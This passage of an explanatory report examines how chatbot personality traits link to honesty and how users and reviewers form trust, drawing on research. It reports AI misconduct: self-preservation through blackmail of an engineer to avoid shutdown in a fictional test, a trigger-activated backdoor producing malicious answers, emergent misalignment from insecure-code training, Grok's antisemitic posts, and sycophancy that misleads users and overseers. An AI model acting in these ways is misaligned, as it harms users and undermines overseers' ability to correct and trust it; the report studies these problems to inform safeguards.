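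They also trained another copy of the model on the same insecure code, but with requests in which the user asked for flawed code to use in a computer security class. That copy showed no such change. Since the code was identical, writing flawed code can't explain the change in the model's general conduct. A plausible explanation is that secretly sabotaging a user is something a malicious character would do, and that strengthening this character was an easy way for the model to fit the examples.

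OpenAI researchers found support for this explanation in *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (Wang and colleagues, 2025). They found a pattern in the activations of misaligned models that strongly controlled the misalignment, and called it a "toxic persona". Training the model on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the misalignment.

In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular marker appeared in the request. The model then gave malicious answers when the marker was present and seemed normal when it was absent. A user who never included the marker could not detect the problem, however long they talked with the model. In Funder's terms, the behaviour was relevant to the trait but never became available to the judge, in this case the user.

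### Persona vectors

*Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic and elsewhere, offers a way to measure such links directly. The method starts from the name and description of a trait. Another AI model writes pairs of opposing system prompts, one that asks for the trait and one that asks for its opposite, along with questions likely to bring it out. The researchers record the model's activations as it answers under each prompt and subtract one average from the other:

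persona vector = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

The result is a direction in the space of the model's activations. Adding a multiple of this direction while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting one weakens it. The main traits in the study were evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). Tekofsky offers these three as an AI counterpart to the human list, with sycophancy in place of agreeableness.

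Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned two small models on many sets of examples, some written to produce one of the traits and others containing ordinary mistakes, such as faulty mathematics or poor medical advice. How far each round of training moved a model along a trait's vector correlated with how strongly the model later showed that trait, with correlations between .76 and .97.

The further training moved a model along one trait's vector, the more strongly the model also tended to show the other traits, with correlations between .34 and .86. For example, models that became more sycophantic in training often also became more likely to make things up. Training on some sets of faulty mathematics even made models more malicious.

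These correlations partly depend on the choice of training examples. Training sets full of flawed answers are likely to worsen several traits at once, and gentler training might produce weaker links. The two models had only 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the main traits were all undesirable. The study therefore shows that traits can be linked inside a model, but it doesn't establish that warmth is linked to dishonesty in the chatbots people use. A researcher could test this with the same method by calculating vectors for warmth and sycophancy in a current model and checking whether adding the warmth vector increases sycophancy.

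### When character training carries over

If bad habits can spread from insecure code to opinions about world government, a developer might hope that good ones spread as easily. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. The company had earlier put models from several developers in fictional dilemmas. In one of these, some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. According to the company's summary, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs, while no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in this test.

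One successful method was to train older Claude models on conversations very unlike the blackmail scenario, in which the model itself faces a dilemma. In the training conversations, the user is the one who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the assistant gives careful advice. This training cut the models' own misconduct in the fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about AIs that behave well also helped.

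Training on cases that closely resembled the test worked less well, improving the models' scores on that test but not on separate audits of their behaviour. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that examples of good conduct reduced the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, while the same examples with ethical reasoning added reduced it to 3%. It also reports that three million tokens (short pieces of text) of difficult advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of material that imitated the test.

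As with the two kinds of insecure-code request, nearly the same behaviour had different effects on a model depending on the reasons that accompanied it. Examples seem to affect a model's behaviour in a wider range of situations when they include reasons it can apply elsewhere, whether good or bad.

A trait that a model shows in one context may well not carry over to others. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, one of the researchers behind persona vectors, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The assessment is frank, given that Anthropic has strong reasons to want this training to generalize well.

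Published cases probably make traits look more tightly linked than they usually are, because researchers write papers about side effects that surprise them and seldom about the many rounds of training that changed one behaviour and nothing else. Developers also want their character training to carry over, and they judge it by whether it reaches every important situation. They would count a change that reached only half of those situations as a failure, even though it would be plenty for a paper on unexpected side effects.

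People can't easily tell from ordinary conversation whether a model's considerate manner carries over to unsupervised work, so even the developer has to run separate tests.

### Snark and bluntness

Much less is known about snark. Researchers do not appear to have tested, in a controlled study, whether making a model sarcastic changes its honesty, accuracy or safety in unrelated tasks. Dregger and colleagues' chatbot used aggressive humour, for example, but it only recommended films, and people rated how it came across.

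The closest evidence on snark comes from the cold models in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, whose training made them more direct. This directness did not reduce their accuracy and sometimes came with fewer errors. But the models were also emotionally neutral, which is almost the opposite of snarky, since snark conveys amusement or contempt. A snarky model might correct false beliefs more readily because it doesn't try to please the user. Or it might be less accurate because it learned its manner from writing in which people exaggerate and care more about the joke than the facts.

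The best-known case of a change in tone preceding serious misconduct involves Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. On 8 July 2025, Grok's account posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Four days later, xAI apologised and explained what it believed had happened.

The company blamed an update to the software that feeds instructions to the account, and stated that the underlying language model was not the cause. The update was active for 16 hours. xAI reported that it had removed and varied the instructions in experiments to find the ones responsible, and it named three:

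- Grok should tell it like it is and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- It should reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging.

According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to prioritize being engaging over its core values in some circumstances. The instruction to reflect a post's tone also made it follow earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

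This is weaker evidence of a link between an abrasive manner and bad conduct than it first appears. Only the first instruction calls for anything like snark, and it concerns opinions as well as tone. The other two would seem harmless in a prompt for a friendly customer-service chatbot. An instruction to match the user's tone might make a chatbot gentle with a grieving user and hateful with a hateful one, so the tone a reader saw would depend mostly on the user.

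Outsiders can't separate the effects of the three instructions, because xAI didn't publish the results of its experiments and the account doesn't establish what each instruction would have done alone. Plausibly, mirroring caused much of the failure, and the permission to offend removed a restraint. If so, Grok's failure partly resembled sycophancy, even though its manner was far from ingratiating. A user who trusted Grok more because it seemed too rude to flatter anyone would have expected the wrong kind of error.

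A proper test of snark would take fairly little work. Researchers could have a model rewrite the 3,667 replies from the warmth experiment sarcastically, without changing the facts, and train the same five models on the result. They could then give the snarky versions the same questions, with and without false beliefs, and also test whether the models join in when a user is abusive. It would also be worth training one version to tease affectionately and another to be contemptuous, since people call both "snarky".

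### Do warmer chatbots on the market behave differently?

These experiments compare a model with an altered copy of itself. A person who thinks one company's chatbot is warmer than another's is comparing models that differ in training data, size, instructions and much else. There is less evidence about such comparisons, and the differences in manner may be small.

*Same Voice, Different Lab* (Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo, 2026) scored leading models on 144 traits using Elo ratings, the system used in chess to score players from their game results. All the models converged on a systematic, methodical and analytical style and suppressed traits such as remorse and sycophancy. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that models' default personas clustered around the Myers-Briggs types ISTJ and ESTJ, which both describe someone practical, logical and orderly.

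Yet the same 2025 comparison found that the top models differed greatly in sycophancy, even as their reasoning abilities became more alike. A personality type that most models share can't explain why only some of them give in to users. The comparison attributes these differences to each developer's choices in alignment training, not to scale or reasoning power.

The finding that every model suppresses sycophancy and the finding that sycophancy varies a great deal can both be true. All the models may sound more analytical than flattering, and so score low for sycophantic style, but differ in how often they accept a false claim when a user presses it. A model can defend a user's mistake in a methodical tone, with numbered steps. Developers may also have reduced the differences between models in the time between the two studies.

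A larger comparison also found that models were more alike in some behaviours than in others. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations. An LLM judge checked for 809 behaviours, each either good or bad for users. Models showed the good behaviours in 68.7% of the evaluations and avoided the bad ones in 53.1%. The gap between the best and worst models was 15.9 points for showing good behaviours and 38.6 points for avoiding bad ones.

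Emotional support was one of the strengths the models shared. If it is what makes a chatbot seem warm, then users mostly see what the models do equally well. Many of the harmful behaviours appear only in particular situations, so an impression formed in ordinary conversation may not reflect them.

None of these comparisons uses ratings of warmth from one set of conversations to predict honesty in another. Contreras collected people's ratings of 25 models' replies, but compared them with the models' self-descriptions rather than with their conduct in separate tests. The results of the warmth experiment allow a rough estimate of what a study predicting honesty from warmth might find.

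Suppose that released models differ in warmth by about a third as much as the warm models differed from the originals. The effect on errors would then have a standard deviation of about 7.4 / 3 = 2.5 points. Suppose also that the models' error rates vary for all other reasons by 10 points, and that these reasons have nothing to do with warmth. The correlation between warmth and errors would be

2.5 / √(2.5² + 10²) = .24

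In Funder's illustration, a user who knew whether a chatbot was in the warmer half of the market could correctly guess whether it was in the more error-prone half about 62% of the time. Both assumptions are guesses, and the sign of the correlation is uncertain too. If richer companies make chatbots both warmer and more accurate, as in the invented table, the correlation could be zero or reversed.

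A study would need about 130 independent models to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of .24. With ten models, even a correlation of .60 would not be statistically significant, so a ranking in which the warmest models were also the most sycophantic would be weak evidence that the two traits are related. Adding several versions from each developer would help less than adding independent models, a limitation that also applies to Contreras's 25 models.

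### What a ranking can hide

If one LLM judge scores the same replies for both warmth and sycophancy, sympathetic phrasing might raise both scores, just as the halo effect leads people to rate someone higher on unrelated qualities. The models' rankings on the two traits would then agree because of the judge's bias, even if warmer models were no more likely to agree with users who are wrong. A benchmark could avoid this by measuring warmth from people's impressions of everyday conversations and sycophancy from whether models change their answers to factual questions.

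ImpactBench gave its judge specific behaviours to check, and the majority of expert reviewers agreed with the judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was .667. This agreement is high enough to be useful, but about one in six of the reviewed verdicts was open to dispute.

Rankings also depend on how the tests are designed and scored. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found that theirs shifted with the benchmark, the age of the simulated user and the weight given to each measure. Suppose one model shows good behaviours 75% of the time and avoids bad ones 40% of the time, while another manages 65% and 60%. With equal weights, the second model wins by 62.5 to 57.5. If showing good behaviours counts three times as much as avoiding bad ones, the same results put the first model ahead by about 66 to 64.

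Even a ranking that everyone accepted wouldn't show why the models differ. If warm models turned out to be more sycophantic, a company would still need an experiment like the one with the cold models to learn whether making its own model colder would make it more honest. A customer could use the ranking without knowing the cause, as long as the companies hadn't changed their models or prompts since it was made.

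The topic may matter as much as the choice of chatbot. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. The classifier checked whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. According to the company's report, which Willison quotes, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

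Since the overall figure was 9%, the rate across the remaining topics must have been below that. The percentages don't isolate the effect of the topic, because people who ask about spirituality may put more pressure on Claude to agree, or Claude may have fewer facts to rely on. But someone who had found Claude frank on other subjects, whether through their own tests or a benchmark, would have had little warning of how often it was sycophantic about spirituality.

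## How perceived traits affect trust and oversight

Someone who had found Claude frank in the past might also check its answers less carefully. For that to happen, the impression would have to raise trust, trust would have to lead the person to rely on the chatbot, and relying on it would have to lead them to check it less. Researchers have measured the first of these steps several times, mostly by asking people for ratings. They have less evidence about whether trust changes what people do, and the main experiments on chatbot personality did not record whether people checked the answers.

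### From manner to trust

In *Vibe Check*, Rahman and Desai (2026) had 150 American adults plan a day in New York with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. The system prompt set all Big Five traits to the same level (low, medium or high), with emotional stability in place of neuroticism. Fifty people used each version for up to 10 minutes and then rated it.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.30 | 5.79 | 5.52 |
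| Intelligence (1 to 5) | 3.88 | 4.31 | 3.82 |
| Intention to use it (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 5.26 | 4.58 |
| People who finished all seven planning tasks | 44 | 41 | 45 |

People rated the medium version higher than the low one on all six qualities. They rated it reliably higher than the high version only on intelligence and likeability, so its small lead in trust over the high version could easily be chance.

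All three versions ran on the same model, and people who used the medium version were no more likely to finish, so the higher intelligence ratings look like a halo effect. But the prompts also described how diligent the chatbot should be, and a version prompted to be less diligent may have produced worse itineraries. Rahman and Desai did not grade the itineraries. They also varied all five traits together, so their results can't show whether kindness, calm or carefulness increased trust.

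People also trusted a chatbot more when its trait levels were close to their own (a correlation of .29). Much of this correlation probably came from which version of the chatbot they used, since some versions were closer to the average person than others. On the researchers' similarity scale, which runs from 0 to 1, a person with the sample's average traits would score .80 with the medium chatbot, .62 with the high one and .34 with the low one. After controlling for version, similarity accounted for only another 2.5% of the variation in trust.

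### From trust to action

In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) recruited 360 people in the EU and UK who had given to charity before. Each had a three-minute chat with a GPT-4o chatbot that asked for donations to an invented wildlife charity. The chatbot had one of eight personas, which were either optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. The study recorded participants' ratings and how much of a virtual €10 they decided to give after the chat.

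The persona had no statistically significant effect on donations (*p* = .07), but it did affect ratings. Pessimistic chatbots scored 0.22 points lower for trust and 0.37 lower for competence than optimistic ones. Rational chatbots scored 0.36 higher for competence than emotional ones. The prompt told every persona to invent realistic data and stories, and the rational chatbots used more of these made-up numbers.

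Each extra point in participants' trust ratings was associated with a donation €0.97 larger, and each extra point in their competence ratings with one €0.92 larger. If the ratings had caused the donations and nothing else had differed, pessimistic chatbots would have raised about €0.55 less per person (0.22 × 0.97 + 0.37 × 0.92). They actually raised slightly more, though the difference was only marginally significant.

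Perhaps the gloomy appeals made the need seem greater, which offset the loss of trust. Or trust may not have caused the donations. Participants filled in the trust questionnaire after deciding what to give, and someone who has just given €8 has a reason to say that the chatbot seemed trustworthy. The experiment shows that trust and giving are correlated, but not that a chatbot can increase donations by making people trust it more.

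People also had trouble telling the traits apart. When Genç and colleagues asked another 193 people to identify the personas, 89% were right about optimism but only 59% about authority. Fewer than a quarter recognised a submissive chatbot as submissive if it was also optimistic, perhaps because cheerfulness sounds confident.

### Why flattery can seem honest

Trust is an unreliable guide to how well a chatbot behaves. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that trust can rise when a chatbot behaves badly. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

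The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in such a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their actions.

Sycophantic replies strengthened people's belief that they were in the right by 25 to 62% and reduced their willingness to apologise or make amends by 10 to 28%. Yet people trusted the sycophantic chatbot's ability 6 to 8% more and its integrity 6 to 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They often called it "objective", "fair" or "honest". In terms of the lens model, they treated agreement as a sign of honesty when it was a sign of dishonesty.

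These ratings all measure attitudes and intentions. The study's only measure of behaviour came from letters participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. Among those who had received critical replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones. Cheng and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, but it is better evidence of a practical effect than the ratings.

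The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference in trust may therefore have come from people rating a chatbot lower because it criticised them.

In one experiment, some replies were warm and human-like and others were neutral and machine-like, but the tone made no reliable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training a model to be warm makes it more likely to agree with false beliefs. But when a reader receives a sycophantic answer, its content seems to affect them whatever its tone, so choosing a curt style from a menu would give them little protection.

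In another experiment, some participants believed a person had written the reply and others believed an AI had. Those who believed it was an AI trusted the reply less but were influenced by it just as much. An employee who claims to be sceptical of AI may therefore still be following its suggestions.

None of these experiments recorded whether people checked what the chatbot told them. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of AI-generated diagrams and tested how this affected 577 people's reliance on the AI. Researchers could adapt this method by keeping the errors constant, varying the assistant's warmth, and counting how many errors people catch.

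### Predicting the next answer

People also rely on a chatbot because of what they have seen it get right. After seeing how a model answered one question, they adjust their belief about whether it will answer another correctly, and they use it for the questions they expect it to get right. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls the rule people use to make this adjustment the *human generalization function*.

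A benchmark gives every model the same questions, but people choose different questions for different models. The performance of a model *f* in actual use is therefore

performance = Σ *h*(*x*|*f*) · *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

where *h*(*x*|*f*) is the share of the model's use that goes to question *x*, and *t* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A better model has more 1s, but it may also lead people to ask it the wrong questions.

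Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two models. Model 1 can do arithmetic and nothing else, and users realise this. Model 2 can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. Users see it solve a hard problem and conclude that it can do all mathematics. If they divide their questions to Model 2 equally, the formula gives:

| | Model 1: share of use | Model 1: correct? | Model 2: share of use | Model 2: correct? |
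|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Single-variable calculus | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Multivariable calculus | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Performance in use | **1.00** | | **.67** | |

Model 2 can answer everything Model 1 can and more, but a third of the answers people get from it are wrong. With 100 questions of each kind, Model 2 gives 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones, while Model 1 gives 100 right answers and no wrong ones. People are worse off with Model 2 only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good, which may be the case for questions about drug doses but not for homework.

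To find out how people generalize, the researchers collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 kinds of task, such as law, mathematics and logic puzzles. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimates, so the researchers focused on pairs that seemed likely to prompt a revision. They then trained a small language model, BERT, to predict the revisions.

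Finally, they compared BERT's predictions of people's confidence with the answers of eight models. A model scored well if people would be confident about its right answers and doubtful about its wrong ones. They also varied how much wrong answers counted. The percentages in the table show how sure a person would need to be before using the model under each weighting. At 50%, right and wrong answers count equally, and at 99%, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one.

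| Model | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | .466 | .397 | .393 | .392 |
| Llama 2 70B | .512 | .393 | .384 | .381 |
| GPT-4 | .569 | .408 | .386 | .379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models when errors were minor and the worst when they were very serious (the 99% setting). This reversal is the study's best-known result, but it is small. At 99%, the score is close to how much people would doubt a model's wrong answers, on average, which was about 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for Alpaca. The estimates come from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so a one-point difference could be due to chance. A safer conclusion is that people would be about equally overconfident in both models' wrong answers, even though GPT-4 was far more capable.

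People generalized more accurately about one another than about language models, according to MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people*. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) offer an explanation in *Human Learning about AI*. People assume that tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI, so they read too much into a success on a hard task or a failure on an easy one. In a field experiment with a parenting-advice chatbot, Dreyfuss and Raux also found that unhelpful answers reduced users' trust and use more when they were unlike what a person would have said than when they were equally uninformative but sounded more human.

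The eight models are now old, and someone would need to repeat the measurement with current ones. Llama 2 70B worked out an economic quantity correctly and then failed at simple arithmetic, which would be surprising today. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI systems passed human experts on a growing set of well-defined tasks between 2023 and 2026. But their abilities are still uneven. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* notes that a person who is good at one task is often good at similar ones, while AI can excel at one problem and fail at another much like it.

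Better models will make fewer errors. However, users who haven't seen an error in months have less reason to keep checking, so they may miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

### From competence to character

Vafa and colleagues studied whether people can predict when a model will answer correctly, so applying their formula to character is only an analogy. In this analogy, *h* describes when people leave a chatbot unchecked, and *t* describes whether it behaves well in those situations. The user with the tablets saw the chatbot be kind about moving house and expected it to be honest about medicine, much as the users of Model 2 saw it do one kind of calculus and expected it to do the other. A warm chatbot could do more harm than a cold one that was slightly less honest, because people would leave it unchecked in more situations where it fails.

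The analogy to math may understate the problem, because people can often discover that a sum is wrong but may never learn that a chatbot was telling them what they wanted to hear. But most people have met someone charming and dishonest, so they may be more careful about assuming that a charming chatbot is honest than about assuming that one that can do multivariable calculus can also do single-variable calculus.

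*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) provides the closest direct evidence. Participants made choices about risk, patience, fairness and strategy, which depend on preferences and mostly have no correct answer. They then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user and earned a bonus if they were close. On every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants also tended to predict that GPT-4o would choose as they had.

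This could lead people to delegate too much. Suppose the average person would put €40 out of €100 into a risky investment, a cautious user would put in €20, and GPT-4o would put in €60. The user anticipates only half of GPT-4o's difference from the average and assumes that it shares half of their own caution, so they predict that it will invest 40 + 10 − 10 = €40. This is €20 more than they want, but GPT-4o would actually invest €40 more than they want. In the model that He and colleagues use, the loss grows with the square of this difference, so the user expects a quarter of the real loss and may delegate a decision that they should have made themselves.

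The "halves" in this example are invented, and the experiment measured predictions, not delegation. But even with money at stake, participants who were trying to be accurate still assumed the model's preferences were like their own. Those with more AI experience did no better.

### People who supervise models

Company employees who test models, review their work and approve their release also form impressions of a model's character. The experiments above studied members of the public, so some results may not apply to these professionals, who know more about how models fail and have a duty to look for failures.

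There is a good case for listening to the impressions of people who have used many models, because they may notice something odd that a test's designers didn't think of, even if they can't name it. Some OpenAI testers said that the April 2025 version of GPT-4o "felt" slightly off. The model turned out to be sycophantic, which OpenAI had no test for at the time.

A person who reads a whole conversation can also see a gradual change that a test of one reply at a time would miss. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a model that began by asking a student for their own ideas and ended by supplying a thesis, an outline and a complete essay.

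The same impressions are much less reliable as evidence that a model is safe. A pleasant manner can raise a reviewer's opinion of the model's honesty through the halo effect. Familiarity may make this worse, since months of smooth work on one kind of task are weak evidence of how the model will do on others. A reviewer also sees the model in few situations. If a model does something seriously wrong in 2% of conversations, someone who reads 20 random conversations has a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of seeing no failures. If the failure occurs only in a situation the reviewer never tries, reading more conversations from other situations won't reveal it.

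Impressions could also weaken supervision by changing how much people check. In this invented example, reviewers oversee two models that each complete 1,000 tasks, and they catch 80% of the failures in the work they check:

| | Blunt model | Pleasant model |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 30 | 20 |
| Share of tasks checked | 50% | 10% |
| Failures caught | 12 | 1.6 |
| Failures missed | 18 | 18.4 |

The pleasant model fails a third less often, but about as many of its failures go unnoticed because reviewers check its work less. It is unclear whether real reviewers relax this much with a likeable model. A company could find out from its own records by comparing how often staff check each model's work with how much they say they trust it.

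If an experienced tester is uneasy about a model, the company should investigate before releasing it, even if the tester can't explain why. If testers like the model, that should not count as evidence that it is safe or excuse it from any test. Some investigations will cause unnecessary delays, since a tester may simply dislike a new style. But a delay usually does less harm than releasing a model that flatters millions of people, and the investigation may produce a test the company can reuse.

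### Practical safeguards

An organisation that wants to know how a chatbot behaves should test it in the setting where people will use it. A hospital, for example, could take a random sample of its chatbot's answers to patients and have pharmacists check them. If they found no serious errors in 300 answers, the true rate would probably be below about 1%. The hospital would need to test the finished product with its own system prompt, and repeat the test after each update. The sample should also deliberately include some users who state false beliefs, because random sampling may pick up too few of them.

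Tone and conduct need separate scores, preferably from separate raters, so that a friendly manner can't raise the score for honesty. One group could read the chatbot's replies and rate how warm they seem. The other could see only the factual claims, listed in plain sentences, and mark each one right or wrong.

ImpactBench follows part of this advice by scoring good behaviours separately from bad ones. It tests each behaviour in three situations, each with a teenage and an adult version, using a simulated user whose hidden aim puts pressure on the model. On physical health, models showed the good behaviours 72.9% of the time but avoided the bad ones only 34.9% of the time. MIT Media Lab attributes the low figure largely to models offering diagnoses and recommending medication without involving a clinician. The user with the tablets could not have seen this weakness in a single score for helpfulness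 on health.

The results for emotional conversations are similar. Models often encouraged healthy ways of coping, but they avoided inviting the user to keep talking in only 1.7% of the relevant tests and avoided pet names or endearments in 13.3%. Users may well enjoy these invitations and endearments and rate the chatbot as warmer because of them.

A behavioural score still depends on someone's judgement of what happened. The experts who reviewed some of ImpactBench's verdicts for Archiwaranguprok and colleagues usually agreed with the LLM judge, but they agreed much less with one another. Agreement among the experts ranged from .121 to .538 depending on the behaviour, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They reviewed only 18 of the 809 behaviours. When the LLM judge assessed the same conversations three times, it gave the same verdict each time in 82.5% of cases.

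Behaviours on which experts barely agree need clearer definitions before anyone uses their scores to approve a release. This disagreement is also a reason to publish agreement figures for each behaviour, since an overall figure can make a vague measure look as good as a clear one.

Blind comparison removes another source of bias. Evaluators see replies in random order, without the names of the models or companies, so they can't favour the one they know or the one their employer made. The ImpactBench team had experts compare six models blind to choose which would play the user. Blinding doesn't hide a chatbot's manner, so it works best combined with separate scores. It may not be enough for LLM judges. The Center for Humane Technology warns that a judge can favour models from its own family even when it shouldn't be able to tell which model it is scoring. Companies that use LLM judges should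 therefore adopt Contreras's rule that no judge rates its own developer's models.

ImpactBench's scores come from stress tests, so they don't show how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use. They also describe models rather than finished products, whose system prompts, memory and safeguards may change the results. A company could use the scores to decide what to test for in its own product, but it would still need to run those tests. Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators could require behavioural audits before release, because companies have little commercial reason to remove flattery that brings users back.
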